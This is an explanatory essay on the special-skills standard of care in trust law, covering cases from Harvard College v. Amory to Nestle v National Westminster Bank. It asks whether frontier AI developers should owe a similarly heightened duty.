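# Do AI developers owe the heightened care that trust law asks of expert trustees?

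## What do "trustee", "prudence" and "standard of care" mean?

A standard of care is the level of conduct against which a court measures what someone did. Courts usually hold everyone to the same standard, the conduct of a careful person of ordinary ability. Trust law, which governs people who hold property for the benefit of others, is stricter with experts. A trustee who has special skills, or who got the job by claiming them, must use them. A few companies now train AI models whose dangers they are unusually well placed to study, and it is an open question whether those companies also owe more care than an ordinary prudent person would.

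### Trusts and trustees

Suppose two parents leave $400,000 to a bank, which must invest the money, pay for their two children's schooling out of the income, and give the children whatever is left when the younger one turns 25. This is a trust, with the parents as settlors, the bank as trustee and the children as beneficiaries. It differs from a gift because ownership is split. The bank has legal title, so it can buy and sell as any owner could, but it may use that power only for the children. Lathrop GPM, an American law firm, calls this a "bifurcation of interests" in a 2023 handout.

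The children did not choose the bank, can't easily judge its investments, and bear the losses, so courts impose duties on the bank. *King v. Talbot*, an old New York judgment on trust investments, describes a trustee's duty as one "to be faithful, to be diligent, to be prudent". Lawyers today mostly sort this into loyalty and care.

Loyalty means that the bank must act for the children and not for itself. If the bank lends their money on a second mortgage over a building that the bank owns, the loan is wrongful even if it is sound, because the bank is dealing with itself. The official comments to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute for trustees reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), use nearly this example. Loyalty also requires a trustee to keep trust money separate from its own, so paying the $400,000 into its own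 account is a breach. But according to CALI's *Treatment of Trust Property*, a chapter of a law-school textbook, the trustee pays only for losses that the mixing caused. It owes the children the money if its creditors seize the account, but not if a thief empties it.

Care, which trust lawyers usually call prudence, is about competence and attention. In a California case that the Act's drafters cite, the trustees lent trust money on a junior mortgage over unimproved land, never had the land appraised, and accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. Competence and honesty are separate, so an honest trustee can still fail in this way.

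A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, which is anyone who has undertaken to act for another and so owes that person loyalty and care. Lawyers owe such duties to their clients, and the person who settles a dead relative's estate owes them to the heirs. Trustees owe the strictest duties, but these are mostly default rules. The parents could have written a lower standard of care into the terms, and beneficiaries who are all capable and properly informed can excuse a breach. Otherwise, a trustee who breaches a duty may have to make good the loss and may be removed.

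### From the prudent man to the prudent investor

In 1830, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave the classic American answer to how careful a trustee must be, in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. John McLean had died in 1823, leaving $50,000 to two trustees, his wife's brother and her cousin. They were to invest the money and pay her the income, and after her death Harvard and the hospital would each get half. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. When the shares fell, the two institutions demanded that the surviving trustee, Francis Amory, make up the loss.

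Their lawyers relied on English authority that only securities whose capital the government backed were safe enough for a trust. Justice Samuel Putnam disagreed and found that Amory owed nothing. He pointed out that government credit had sunk badly at the end of the last war, and that a title to land may fail even after the most careful investigation. "Do what you will," he wrote, "the capital is at hazard." He said a trustee must observe how "men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs", meaning how they invest for the long term, not how they speculate.

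The passage mattered less to the outcome of the case than its fame suggests. Putnam also relied on McLean's will, which left the choice of investments to the trustees' own judgment, and he said that trustees given such discretion should answer only for gross neglect and wilful mismanagement. A probate court had also approved the selection of shares in 1824, and no one had appealed. But later lawyers took the passage from the opinion, along with two ideas that appear near it. One is that a court should judge a decision as it looked at the time. In this case, shares in one of the companies had risen 20 per cent in the first two years or so. The other is Putnam's concern that no prudent man would risk serving as a trustee if he had to cover losses that were not his fault.

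Over the next century and a half, the flexible test became more rigid. Some states drew up "legal lists" of approved trust investments, and judges treated whole categories, such as junior mortgages and new ventures, as off limits. But long-term bonds, once considered the ideal trust investment, turned out to carry serious inflation risk. In the early 1990s, reformers replaced the "prudent man" rule with the "prudent investor" rule. Under the newer rule, no type of investment is imprudent in itself, and courts judge each holding as part of the whole portfolio. The trustee should normally diversify and take on as much risk as suits the trust. In the drafters' example, a fund supporting an elderly widow of modest means can bear less risk than one building wealth for a rich young heir.

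The method of comparison carried over. The official comment to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act calls the standard "objective" and likens it to the "reasonable person" of accident law. A trustee must behave as other trustees "similarly situated" would behave, and doing one's sincere best is no defence. The standard therefore depends heavily on which other trustees count as similar. It would be odd to compare a bank's trust department with an uncle who has never bought a share, and the special-skills rule largely serves to rule out that comparison.

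The standard also applies to conduct, not results. In *Estate of Cooper*, a Washington case that CALI reprints, Fermore Cooper managed a fund under his late wife's will. He took the income for life, and her children were to get the rest. By his accountant's figures, the fund had grown from about $800,000 to about $1.28 million. Despite this growth, the judges upheld an order that he repay part of it, because he had tilted the investments towards those that paid income to him.

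### Restatements and uniform acts

In the United States, trust law and accident law are mainly state law, and judges developed much of both case by case. Two organizations try to keep this law coherent, and courts often cite their texts.

The American Law Institute, a society of judges, lawyers and legal scholars founded in 1923, publishes the Restatements. Each one sets out the rules of a field in numbered sections, as clearly as a statute would, but addresses courts in the language of a judge announcing the law (American Law Institute, 2025). Drafters called Reporters write each text, which becomes the Institute's position only when both its Council and its members have approved it.

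A Restatement is not a simple tally of what courts have decided. According to The ALI Adviser, the Institute's own site, the drafters weigh four things:

- which rule most courts follow,
- which way recent decisions are moving,
- which rule fits best with the rest of the law,
- which rule has the better consequences.

If thirty states have adopted one rule but the last twenty to consider the question adopted another, the drafters may side with the twenty, and they should say so openly. A section of a Restatement can therefore be a little ahead of the law it describes. But the Institute concedes that, as an unelected body, it has "no special authority" to make major changes in public policy.

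The Restatements do not bind judges by themselves. Brooklyn Law School's research guide classes them as commentary rather than primary law, but reports that many courts find them highly persuasive because of the American Law Institute's prestige and its careful drafting, which can take from 9 to 21 years. Once a state's highest court adopts a section as the basis for a decision, lower courts in that state have to follow it.

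Uniform acts reach the same end through legislatures. The Uniform Law Commission, a group of more than 300 lawyers that includes practitioners, judges, professors and some state legislators, drafts statutes on subjects where its members think the states should agree. When the commissioners approve a uniform act, it is "not law anywhere in the United States", as Dahlberg and Morris write in an explainer. Each legislature decides whether to enact it and may change the wording first. Once a legislature enacts it, judges in that state apply it as they would any other statute.

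The Institute restated the prudent investor rule in 1992, and the Commission drew on that text for its Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994. By June 1996 a New Jersey Senate committee was recommending a bill to replace the state's "prudent man rule" with many of the Act's provisions, as described in the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 1092* (1996). The Maine bill did something similar with local adjustments, including a note that the state's rules on using outside evidence to interpret a trust would not change.

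### Negligence and the reasonable person

Most people harmed by someone else's carelessness never entrusted that person with anything. Their claim is for negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. The injured person must prove four things.

The first element of negligence is a duty. A trustee owes duties to particular beneficiaries, starting when the trustee accepts the role. The duty in negligence doesn't depend on accepting a role. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a duty that a person or company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The second element is breach, which means that the defendant fell short of what a reasonable person would have done in the same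 circumstances. Courts treat a broken safety statute, or a departure from the industry's usual precautions, as strong evidence of breach. The third is causation, which means that the breach caused the injury. The fourth is harm of a kind that courts compensate, typically bodily injury or property damage. All four are necessary. Where courts apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who store explosives in populated areas, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was.

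The best-known account of breach comes from Judge Learned Hand in the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Men from a tug adjusted the lines badly, and the whole group drifted off. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge with nobody aboard.

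Hand reviewed a century of decisions on absent attendants and found no general rule in them. He proposed that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability (P) that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures on any of the three factors. He reasoned that careless work was quite foreseeable because the harbour was crowded in wartime, the January days were short, and barges were moving in and out in haste. He accepted that an attendant must be able to leave his barge at times, but thought it fair to expect one aboard during working hours.

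The damages in the case depended on what the attendant's absence had caused. Hand thought the men from the tug would have ignored the attendant's protests and the barges would have drifted anyway, so the owner recovered in full for the collision. But an attendant on board would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close by, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

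Hand's P was the whole probability of an accident. Most precautions only reduce that probability, so the more exact version of the test counts only the reduction. Suppose an accident would cost $10 million, and a safeguard would cut its yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. That reduction of 0.0008 lowers the expected loss by $8,000 a year, so a reasonable person would buy the safeguard if it cost less than $8,000 a year.

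When the possible loss (L) is very large, even a tiny probability (P) of it can justify an expensive precaution, so most of the argument is about P. Some defendants know much more about P than others do, and courts in negligence cases count that knowledge against them.

### The question, in three versions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Van der Merwe and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies also test their own models for dangerous abilities, which is why one might compare them to expert trustees.

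Whether AI developers owe a stricter duty than an ordinary prudent person can mean at least three things. The legal question is whether a court today would treat a developer as a trustee or some other fiduciary and, if not, whether negligence law already expects more of a company that knows more. The ethical question is what a company that understands a danger better than anyone else, and has said so publicly, ought to do about it, even where no court would order it to act. The policy question is whether AI would be safer if judges or legislators imposed the stricter duty.

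The answer can be yes for one version of the question and no for another. Developers could have a moral obligation that no existing legal rule captures. A legal duty could rest on sound moral reasons and still backfire if a company decided that the cheapest way to meet a standard based on its knowledge was to know less. The trust rule was made for people who hold other people's property, so applying it to companies that train AI models is an argument by analogy that needs a separate defence in each of the three versions.

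## What does trust law ask of a trustee with special skills?

Section 2(f) of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which many American states have adopted, requires a trustee who has special skills or expertise to use them. It places the same duty on a trustee who got the position by claiming to have them. The bank that holds $400,000 for two children would come under both parts of the rule if it runs an investment department and described that department to the parents.

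### How the wording developed

Section 174 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959) requires every trustee to use the care and skill that "a man of ordinary prudence" would use with his own property. A trustee who has greater skill, or who "procures his appointment" by representing that he has it, must use that greater skill.

Ten years later the drafters of the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on wills and estates, wrote a similar rule into section 7-302. Hawaii's version, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Trustee's standard of care and performance* (1976), keeps the rule's two parts. All trustees must act as a prudent person would when dealing with someone else's property. Trustees who have special skills, or whom settlors chose "on the basis of representations" of such skills, must also use those skills. The terms of the trust can override the whole section.

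The 1994 drafters derived section 2(f) from the Probate Code, according to the official comments that the Maine Legislature reprinted. The Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a model statute that covers most of trust law, repeats the rule almost word for word in section 806. The Maine Legislature also enacted that section, as *Trustee's skills* (2003). The main difference is that section 2(f) belongs to a statute about investing and managing trust assets, while section 806 applies to everything a trustee does. An accountant who serves as trustee under section 806 must therefore use her training to keep the trust's books as well as to pick its investments.

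The Institute's current version is section 77 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, published in 2007. It has the same two grounds, but it covers special facilities as well as greater skill. The officer who manages the children's $400,000 may have only ordinary skill, but if the bank has a research desk, the bank must use it. This shifts the rule somewhat from what a trustee knows towards what a trustee could easily find out.

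None of these texts defines special skills. Section 174 comes closest, because it compares the trustee with a person of ordinary prudence, so any skill above that person's is special. On that reading, a retired teacher who has followed the bond market closely for thirty years could have special skills without any qualification.

### Having a skill and claiming one

A trustee owes heightened care if they have special skills, even if the settlor didn't know about them. A trustee who told the settlor they had such skills also owes this care, even if the statement was false.

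Suppose the children's trust owns bonds in a company whose accounts contain a footnote about a loan due next year. A credit analyst would see from the footnote that the company may be unable to pay, but most careful people would miss this. The trustee might be any of four people.

| Trustee | Ground for a stricter duty | What the trustee must use |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and said so: a former credit analyst who offered the parents her expertise | Actual and represented skill | Her own skill, or the skill she claimed if that was greater |
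| Skilled and silent: the children's aunt, a former credit analyst whose work never came up | Actual skill | Her own skill |
| Unskilled but claimed skill: a neighbour who falsely told the parents he had been a credit analyst | Represented skill | The skill he claimed |
| Unskilled and silent: an uncle with no financial training, who claimed none | None | Ordinary prudence |

The aunt is a harder case than the analyst who advertised her skill, because nobody relied on the aunt's training and she may be unpaid. The uniform acts and both Restatements still require her to read the accounts as an analyst would. If she skims them as a layperson might and the company defaults, she has breached her duty, even though her brother would not have breached his by doing the same thing. Whether that is fair to her depends on why the rule exists.

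The Utah Legislature's *Prudent investor rule* (2025), in force since May of that year, requires trustees to use their special skills only if the settlor named them because they claimed to have those skills. The legislature probably left out unclaimed skills on purpose, since the state's earlier version of section 806, reproduced in Justia's *Trustee's skills* (2011), also covered only claimed skills. Under this wording, the aunt who never mentioned her training owes only ordinary prudence, unless a judge treats that training as one of the circumstances a prudent investor in her place would consider.

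The uniform acts require the neighbour to use "those" skills, though he has none. That requirement makes sense only if he must perform at the level he claimed. Georgia's statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, comes close to stating this, with separate rules for the two cases. A trustee who has special investment skills has "a duty to use" them, while one who got the job by claiming them "shall be held liable for failure to make use of such degree of skill". The word "degree" makes the level of skill he claimed the standard for judging him.

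"Held liable" may not be harsher than "duty", because a trustee who breaches a duty and causes a loss generally has to make the loss good anyway. The phrase could matter if the neighbour pleaded that he had honestly done his best with the abilities he had, since it leaves little room for that plea, but the plea would probably fail in other states too.

The texts also differ in how closely the claim must be tied to the appointment. Both uniform acts require the settlor to have named the trustee "in reliance upon" the claim. If the parents knew that the neighbour was boasting and chose him because he lived next door, his boast does not trigger the duty, and he is in the same position as the uncle. Hawaii's phrase is a little looser because it doesn't specify who made the representation, so read literally, it might cover a friend's recommendation.

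Louisiana requires no link between a trustee's claim to special skills and the trustee's appointment. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Prudent administration* (2001), it is enough that a trustee "has held himself out" as having special skills. A trust company's advertisement would do, even if the settlor never saw it, and the wording seems to cover a claim the trustee first made years after taking the job. Louisiana's version could most easily extend beyond trusts, because a company can hold itself out to the whole public. A rule that depends on appointment would not fit AI developers, since nobody appoints them on the strength of their claims to expertise.

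### Does the rule raise the standard?

The official comments to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act refer to a "higher standard of care" for a trustee who claims to be an expert or a professional, and state that "the standard for professional trustees is the standard of prudent professionals". But section 2(f) itself only requires trustees to use the skills they have or claimed to have. For some trustees, these two tests lead to different results.

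Suppose a small trust company's analysts are more skilled than the average citizen but less skilled than its rivals' analysts, and the company has never claimed otherwise. They read the footnote, think about it as hard as they can, and miss the danger. The company would have met a duty to use the skill it has, but it would have failed the prudent-professional test, because a competent trust company would have sold the bonds. An outstanding analyst could pass that test by doing what a competent member of her trade would do, but a duty to use her own skill would require more of her.

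In practice the two tests overlap more than this suggests. A firm that charges to act as a trustee can hardly avoid implying that it is competent, and that implied claim would hold it to roughly the standard of its trade. The tests still differ for an unpaid expert who has made no such claim, because she is judged only by her own ability.

A duty to use actual skill arguably does not raise the standard at all. The test is what a prudent person would do in the trustee's position, and the aunt's position includes understanding the footnote. A prudent person who understood it would act. On this view she and the uncle answer to the same standard, and she has to do more only because she understands more. Section 174 instead treats greater skill as an addition to what everyone owes. Both descriptions give the aunt the same duty, but they differ for trustees who understand less than most people,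 because a standard that depends on the trustee's understanding could also require less of them.

Greater skill does not have to mean greater caution, although "heightened care" can suggest it. The Prudent Investor Act requires "reasonable care, skill and caution", and the special-skills sentence affects only the skill. Florida separates the ideas further. In the text that the Florida House of Representatives publishes, the general standard calls for care and caution and does not mention skill, which enters only through the special-skills sentence. (That sentence applies to guardians and to people who manage the estates of the dead, as well as to trustees.)

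A skilled trustee may have to take risks that an amateur would sensibly avoid. The English barrister Pollard, in *The 'Prudence' Test for Trustees in Pension Scheme Investment*, argues that excessive caution can itself be careless, since money in a bank account loses value to inflation. He quotes a former chair of the British pensions regulator, who warned trustees against being "recklessly prudent". An expert in shares who keeps everything in cash for twenty years has not used her skill.

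### Prudent amateurs

The uncle has no special skill and claims none, so his should be the simplest of the four cases. Section 174 holds "the trustee" to ordinary prudence and makes no allowance for one who falls below it. But the comment that measures professionals against prudent professionals also measures amateurs against "prudent amateurs", and it quotes section 174 in support. If prudent amateurs are less capable than people of ordinary prudence, the comment sets a lower standard for the uncle than section 174 does.

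There is some evidence that the drafters meant to go easier on amateurs. When they rejected a suggestion to exempt smaller trusts from the Act, or at least from its requirement to diversify, one reason they gave was that section 2(f) "adjusts helpfully" for the difference between professional and amateur trustees. An adjustment would help a small family trust only if it reduced the duties of the relative who runs it, but section 2(f) adds a duty for some trustees without reducing anyone's. Any relief for amateurs has to come from the general standard, which the comments describe as that of a prudent investor "similarly situated".

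The two can be reconciled if a prudent amateur is a person of ordinary prudence who knows that he is an amateur. Such a person buys a mutual fund, which the American Law Institute's 1992 comments called especially suitable for small trusts, or pays for advice, rather than trying to read bond footnotes. Pollard cites an English judgment of the 1980s under which a trustee's duty of prudence includes seeking advice on matters he does not understand. On this reading, nobody could blame the uncle for missing the footnote, but they could blame him for putting all $400,000 into that company's bonds, because ordinary people know not to do that.

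Trustees must also keep the cost of hiring help reasonable. Under Georgia's statute, whether a cost is reasonable depends partly on the trustee's skills, as well as on the trust's property and purposes. The uncle can therefore justify paying an adviser more easily than the aunt, who could have done much of the work herself.

This reading does not settle the case of trustees who are too inexperienced to notice that they need help. Section 174 makes them liable for the result, but a sympathetic judge might excuse them under the "prudent amateurs" comment. The stricter view is better supported, because legislatures enact the text of a uniform act while the comments only guide its interpretation, and because the same comments describe the standard as objective.

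Ordinary prudence can also require more care than people take with their own money. Section 174 describes the standard in terms of a man dealing with his own property, which people are free to gamble with. In 1886 an English judge, Lord Justice Lindley, thought this would set the standard too low. He asked what an ordinary prudent man would do if he were investing for other people whom he "felt morally bound to provide" for. The Uniform Probate Code likewise refers to the property of another. The Prudent Investor Act ties the standard to the purposes and circumstances of the particular trust, which its drafters hoped would end the argument. An uncle who invests the children's money where he is happy to invest his own may therefore be in breach, whether or not he has special skills.

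### Rules that look to the job

Under the uniform acts, to hold a trustee to an expert's standard of care, a beneficiary has to show what the trustee knew or claimed to know. Some legislatures have removed this requirement for professional trustees.

New York's Prudent Investor Act requires a bank, a trust company or a paid investment adviser that serves as trustee, and any other trustee who claims special investment skills, to show the diligence customary among prudent investors who have such skills. A small trust company with weak analysts would fail this test, because the standard doesn't depend on how good its own analysts are. The clause doesn't cover an unpaid aunt who claims no such skills, so for her it resembles Utah's.

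In England and Wales, section 1 of the Trustee Act 2000 requires a trustee to use such care and skill as is "reasonable in the circumstances". In deciding what is reasonable, a court must consider any special knowledge or experience that the trustee has or holds himself out as having. If he acts in the course of a business or profession, the court must also consider the special knowledge or experience that one could reasonably expect of a person in that line of work. The Act followed a 1999 report by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law. The Commission wrote that the level of care and skill "may increase" for trustees in any of these positions.

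Under section 1, a trustee is judged by the special knowledge he has or claims to have, whether or not whoever appointed him relied on the claim. A solicitor who charges for acting as trustee can't excuse himself by saying he never learned about investments, if people in his line of work normally do. The section differs from the American texts in two further ways. The court must take special knowledge and experience into account, which is softer than a flat duty to use them. The section also covers knowledge, whereas the American texts are about skills and expertise. Someone who learns by chance that a borrower is about to default has knowledge without any skill. The difference rarely matters for trustees, but much of the case for holding AI developers to a stricter duty rests on what they know, and the English wording fits that case better.

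Pollard compares the Trustee Act's duty of care with the duty of company directors under the Companies Act 2006. A director must show the care of a reasonably diligent person who has both the knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone doing that job and the knowledge, skill and experience the director actually has. A director's own expertise can therefore raise the standard, but a lack of it cannot lower it. The same minimum applies to paid and unpaid directors. The Trustee Act applies the expectations of the job only to trustees acting in a business or profession. For a lay trustee with no special skills, it sets no standard more definite than reasonableness.

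### Pension trustees

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs private-sector pension plans in the United States, holds even amateur plan managers to the standard of a knowledgeable person. Section 404 requires whoever manages a plan to act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a prudent man "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters". Lawyers often call this the "prudent expert" rule, though being familiar with a subject takes less than being an expert in it.

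The ERISA standard applies without a trigger. The owner of a small factory who runs the pension plan for his forty workers may have no training in finance, and may have told everyone so. He still has to do as well as someone who knows how such plans work, which in practice usually means hiring people who do. ERISA has no equivalent of the uncle's position among the four trustees. The comments to the Prudent Investor Act call the ERISA standard "comparable" to the older prudent man statutes. The two are similar in structure, but the older statutes did not mention familiarity with the subject.

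Britain has taken nearly the opposite approach. Section 1 of the Trustee Act does not apply when the trustees of an occupational pension scheme invest its money. In 1993 an official committee under Professor Roy Goode recommended a statutory prudent-person duty for these trustees, but Parliament left it out of the Pensions Act 1995. Ten years later ministers wrote new investment rules to implement a European directive that called for a "prudent person" rule, and again left out the general duty. They said that prudence was already central to trust law and that they did not intend to raise trustees' duty of care.

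The older case law therefore still sets the standard, which is that of the ordinary prudent man of business. Pollard thinks that in this setting prudence now amounts to reasonable care, judged in the context of the particular scheme. Parliament requires pension trustees to take advice from qualified people, appoint a fund manager, and have some knowledge and understanding of investment themselves. Pollard thinks a trustee who follows these procedures is unlikely to be in breach unless no reasonable trustee could have reached the decision.

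Ordinary trust law lets a settlor lower the standard of care in the terms of the trust. British pension rules are stricter on this point. Under section 33 of the Pensions Act, no scheme document or agreement can exclude or restrict liability for failing to take care or use skill in investing the members' money.

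## Has the higher standard changed how trust cases are decided?

Judges have said for decades that a professional trustee owes more care than an ordinary one, but this higher standard seems to have decided only a few cases. In the best-known cases where judges stated it, the bank would probably have lost under the ordinary standard too. In others, the bank managed the trust badly for years and paid nothing. A professional trustee can also often avoid the higher duty by having the trust document exclude it.

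### Banks that ordinary prudence would have caught

The usual English authority for the higher standard is the Chancery Division's *Bartlett and Others v. Barclays Bank Trust Co. Ltd* (1980). Barclays' trust company held nearly all the shares in a family property company. The directors took the company into speculative development, and one project, near the Old Bailey in London, lost a lot of money. The trust company had relied on the annual accounts and what it heard at shareholders' meetings. With that holding, it could have obtained regular reports from the board just by asking, and with those it could have stepped in earlier.

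In *Bartlett*, the judge, Brightman, held that a company in the business of managing trusts owes a higher duty than a relative who takes on a trust out of family feeling. But he had already found that the trust company fell short of the standard of the ordinary prudent man of business. Brightman thought such a man would want to know what a company was doing with its money if he owned almost all of it. English lawyers cite the case for the higher duty, but the result did not depend on it.

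The leading American example is the New York Court of Appeals' *Estate of Janes* (1997). Rodney Janes, a businessman and former state senator, died in May 1973 and left $2.5 million in shares, about 71 per cent of it in Eastman Kodak. His executors, a Rochester bank and his widow Cynthia, had to settle the estate before the trusts in his will could take it over. Cynthia was 72 and had never had a job, and the will's main purpose was to support her for the rest of her life.

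That August a bank officer recommended selling enough shares to pay the taxes and fees and keeping the rest. The bank discussed the Kodak shares with Mrs Janes once, in September 1973, when the price was about $139. It told her that it meant to keep most of them but did not explain the arguments for or against doing so. The price fell to about $109 by the end of the year, $63 a year later and $40 in March 1978. By February 1980 the remaining 11,320 shares were worth about $530,000. The objectors also complained, according to Cetient's *In re the Estate of Janes*, that the bank never told the widow or the charities how much the estate had lost.

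The trial judge decided that the bank should have sold the shares by 9 August 1973. He ordered it to pay $6,080,269, the amount the money would have earned in the bank's own diversified share fund. An appeal court thought the right measure was the capital lost, and cut the sum to $4,065,029. The Court of Appeals upheld that figure, which was several times the fall in the shares' value because it included many years of interest.

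The bank had argued that New York law did not penalise a concentrated holding unless something else made it hazardous, and that Kodak was a blue-chip share popular with advisers and mutual funds. The judges refused to apply such a fixed rule and asked whether the bank had met the prudent person standard "under all the facts and circumstances". Later decisions, such as the New York case *Matter of Hyde*, repeat this test.

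The judges also found that the bank had not used the skill it claimed to have, and that it had neglected its own review procedure, which advised special caution once a single holding reached 20 per cent. But the other facts already supported their conclusion, since a careful amateur would have seen the danger in keeping most of an elderly widow's money in one falling share for seven years. Mrs Janes was herself an executor during those years, but the objectors pursued only the bank, so the judges never had to decide how to judge a lay executor.

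### Cases that turned on expertise

New York judges had reason to be wary of basing a decision on the bank's skill alone. In *Investment Responsibility of Professional Trustees*, Laurino (1977), a judge of the Queens court that handles wills and estates, complained that the state held banks and amateurs to the same standard. New York's appeal courts had applied that rule consistently. A few judges had suggested that professionals should be held to a higher standard, but others had replied that such a change was up to the legislature.

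Laurino found it hard to justify holding banks to the same standard as lay trustees when the law already judged a medical specialist by a specialist's skill. A bank could promise a settlor the full attention of its analysts, then ask the court to excuse its mistakes as those of a layman. New York's Prudent Investor Act changed the rule for banks in the 1990s, but *Janes* came under the older law. The bank in that case still had to pay more than $4 million under the single standard that Laurino thought too lenient.

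His examples from other states give a better idea of when expertise matters. In a 1936 Wisconsin case, *In re Church's Will*, a corporate trustee held bonds that the issuer could redeem early by publishing a notice in a local newspaper. The issuer published the notice three times, but the trustee checked only five of the 22 local papers and found out too late to redeem the bonds. The judges made it pay the bonds' $1,000 face value, reasoning that corporate trustees are better equipped to keep track of such things. Laurino thinks an ordinary trustee would probably have escaped liability. The judges didn't consider how they would treat an ordinary trustee, so this is his guess, but it is a sensible one because few careful people would read even five newspapers for notices about their bonds.

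In *Estate of Lohm*, a 1970 Pennsylvania case, the executors were a layman and a lawyer with no estate tax experience, and a tax lawyer helped them. The estate's tax return went in late, which cost the estate more than $35,000. The court judged each person according to their ability, holding the tax lawyer to the highest standard and the layman to the lowest. Both lawyers lost their legal fees, and the executors received $15,000 of the more than $43,000 they had claimed in commissions. Even a layman can understand a filing deadline, so the standard probably affected who bore the blame more than whether anyone did.

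Four years later, in *Estate of Killey*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court heard a case against a bank whose advertising promised to give investments constant attention. The beneficiaries said the bank had given their trust very little attention between 1948 and 1963. The lower court had cleared the bank under the ordinary prudent man rule. The Supreme Court held that the bank had to live up to its claims and sent that part of the case back. The higher standard undid a ruling in the bank's favour, though it did not by itself make the bank liable.

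American pension law has gone further and makes no allowance for trustees' inexperience. In *Katsaros v. Cody* (1984), the Second Circuit upheld the liability of union pension trustees who had approved a loan to a bank without investigating it properly, and did not accept their unfamiliarity with investments as an excuse. The standard mattered because it removed the trustees' most natural defence, although an ordinary prudent person would also have looked into the borrower before lending other people's pension money.

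Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, argues that running a modern portfolio is as specialised as stomach surgery, and that it makes no sense to expect an ordinary trustee to have that skill. Older trust law forbade trustees to delegate investment decisions, so they took advice and then only nominally made the decisions themselves. Once the law allows delegation, a court can ask whether the trustee took care in choosing the manager, giving instructions and checking the results. An amateur can do all of that well, and a trustee who does needs less investment skill of his own.

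### Errors without liability

In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, the trustee's failings lasted for decades. William Nestle died in 1922 and left about £50,000, after debts and taxes, in trust with a bank as trustee. The income was to support his widow and then his two sons, and the capital would eventually go to his granddaughter. When she received the fund in 1986, it was worth £269,203. Prices had risen about twentyfold, so it would have taken £1 million to keep pace.

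The bank never understood the will, which allowed it to buy shares in any British company. It believed that it could buy only shares like those Nestle had owned. It held this belief until 1961, when it misunderstood a new statute instead. It never asked a lawyer. Until 1960 all the shares in the fund that supported the widow were in banks and insurance companies. Lord Justice Staughton found that between 1922 and 1959 the bank had made only one change of investment that circumstances had not forced on it, which he put down to "incompetence or idleness".

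Miss Nestle still lost. All three judges held that she had to prove the errors had left the fund worse off, and that she had not done so. Her best evidence was a comparison with a share index. Between 1922 and 1960, the shares in the widow's fund grew to 4.19 times their starting value, while the index grew to 6.59 times. Lord Justice Dillon did not accept the index as a measure of competence, because 21 of 33 professionally run growth funds had done worse than it between 1974 and 1986. He also refused to compensate her for a lost chance of doing better, because she had given the court no basis for valuing it.

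The bank had a reasonable explanation for the later years. Both sons had moved abroad, so it had put much of the money into government stocks that were free of British tax for people living overseas. When the second son died, these stocks were worth £123,700. Ordinary taxable investments would have needed to be worth £259,953 to leave his daughter as much after death duties.

The higher standard had almost no influence on this result. Lord Justice Leggatt quoted an official committee's view that banks have a "special duty to display expertise", but he then asked only what a prudent businessman would have done, and he ended by calling prudence an "undemanding standard". The two sides had agreed that ordinary prudence was the test.

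A stricter test might have changed the finding on breach. Staughton was inclined to agree with Miss Nestle's expert that the bank should have spread its shares more widely in the 1950s, but he found no breach because he could not say that no prudent trustee would have done as the bank did. He might have found one had he compared the bank with competent professional investors of the time. A higher standard would not have helped Miss Nestle prove loss, for which she needed figures showing what a wider spread of shares would have earned. Dillon thought such evidence could be produced, though it would be difficult and expensive.

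The same gap appears in an Indiana case that CALI reprints. KeyBank held two life insurance policies in trust for Stuart Cochran's daughters. The policies depended on the stock market, which was falling, and an outside consultant estimated that they might lapse within about five years unless someone paid more into them. Cochran had no more money to put in. In 2003 the bank exchanged them for a smaller policy with a guaranteed payment of $2,536,000. Cochran died unexpectedly within a year, at 53, and his daughters received far less than the old policies would have paid.

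The daughters argued that the bank should have looked at more than one alternative. The judges quoted the state's special-skills clause in full but never used it. They accepted that the bank's process had been "certainly less than perfect", but replied that a trustee can always do more. That is a fair answer for an amateur, but when the trustee is a bank with a trust department, the clause raises the question of how many policies a competent professional would have compared. The judges did not ask this, though the answer might not have mattered, because the exchange was a reasonable choice given what anyone knew in 2003.

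### Clauses that lower or waive the standard

The bank in the *Janes* case had a better result over Kodak shares in another trust, funded in 1958. The trust's terms expressed a preference for keeping the shares but allowed a sale for a "compelling reason". Dorsey's *New York Appellate Court Reverses $24 Million* (2006) reports that the bank treated this almost as an order to keep them, and made no serious reduction until late 2001, although the price had plunged in the 1970s. According to the trial decision, published by the New York State Courts, the bank's officers asked its lawyers in December 1997 what "compelling reason" meant, received a prompt answer and did nothing. The trial judge ruled against the bank for $24 million, partly because it had left an inexperienced officer in sole charge. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2006. The bank had the same resources in both cases, and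 the obvious difference between them is the sentence about keeping the shares.

The special-skills rule is only a default, so a settlor can go much further than that sentence did. Clauses that protect a trustee mainly either reduce what the trustee has to do, so that there is no breach, or excuse the trustee from paying for a breach.

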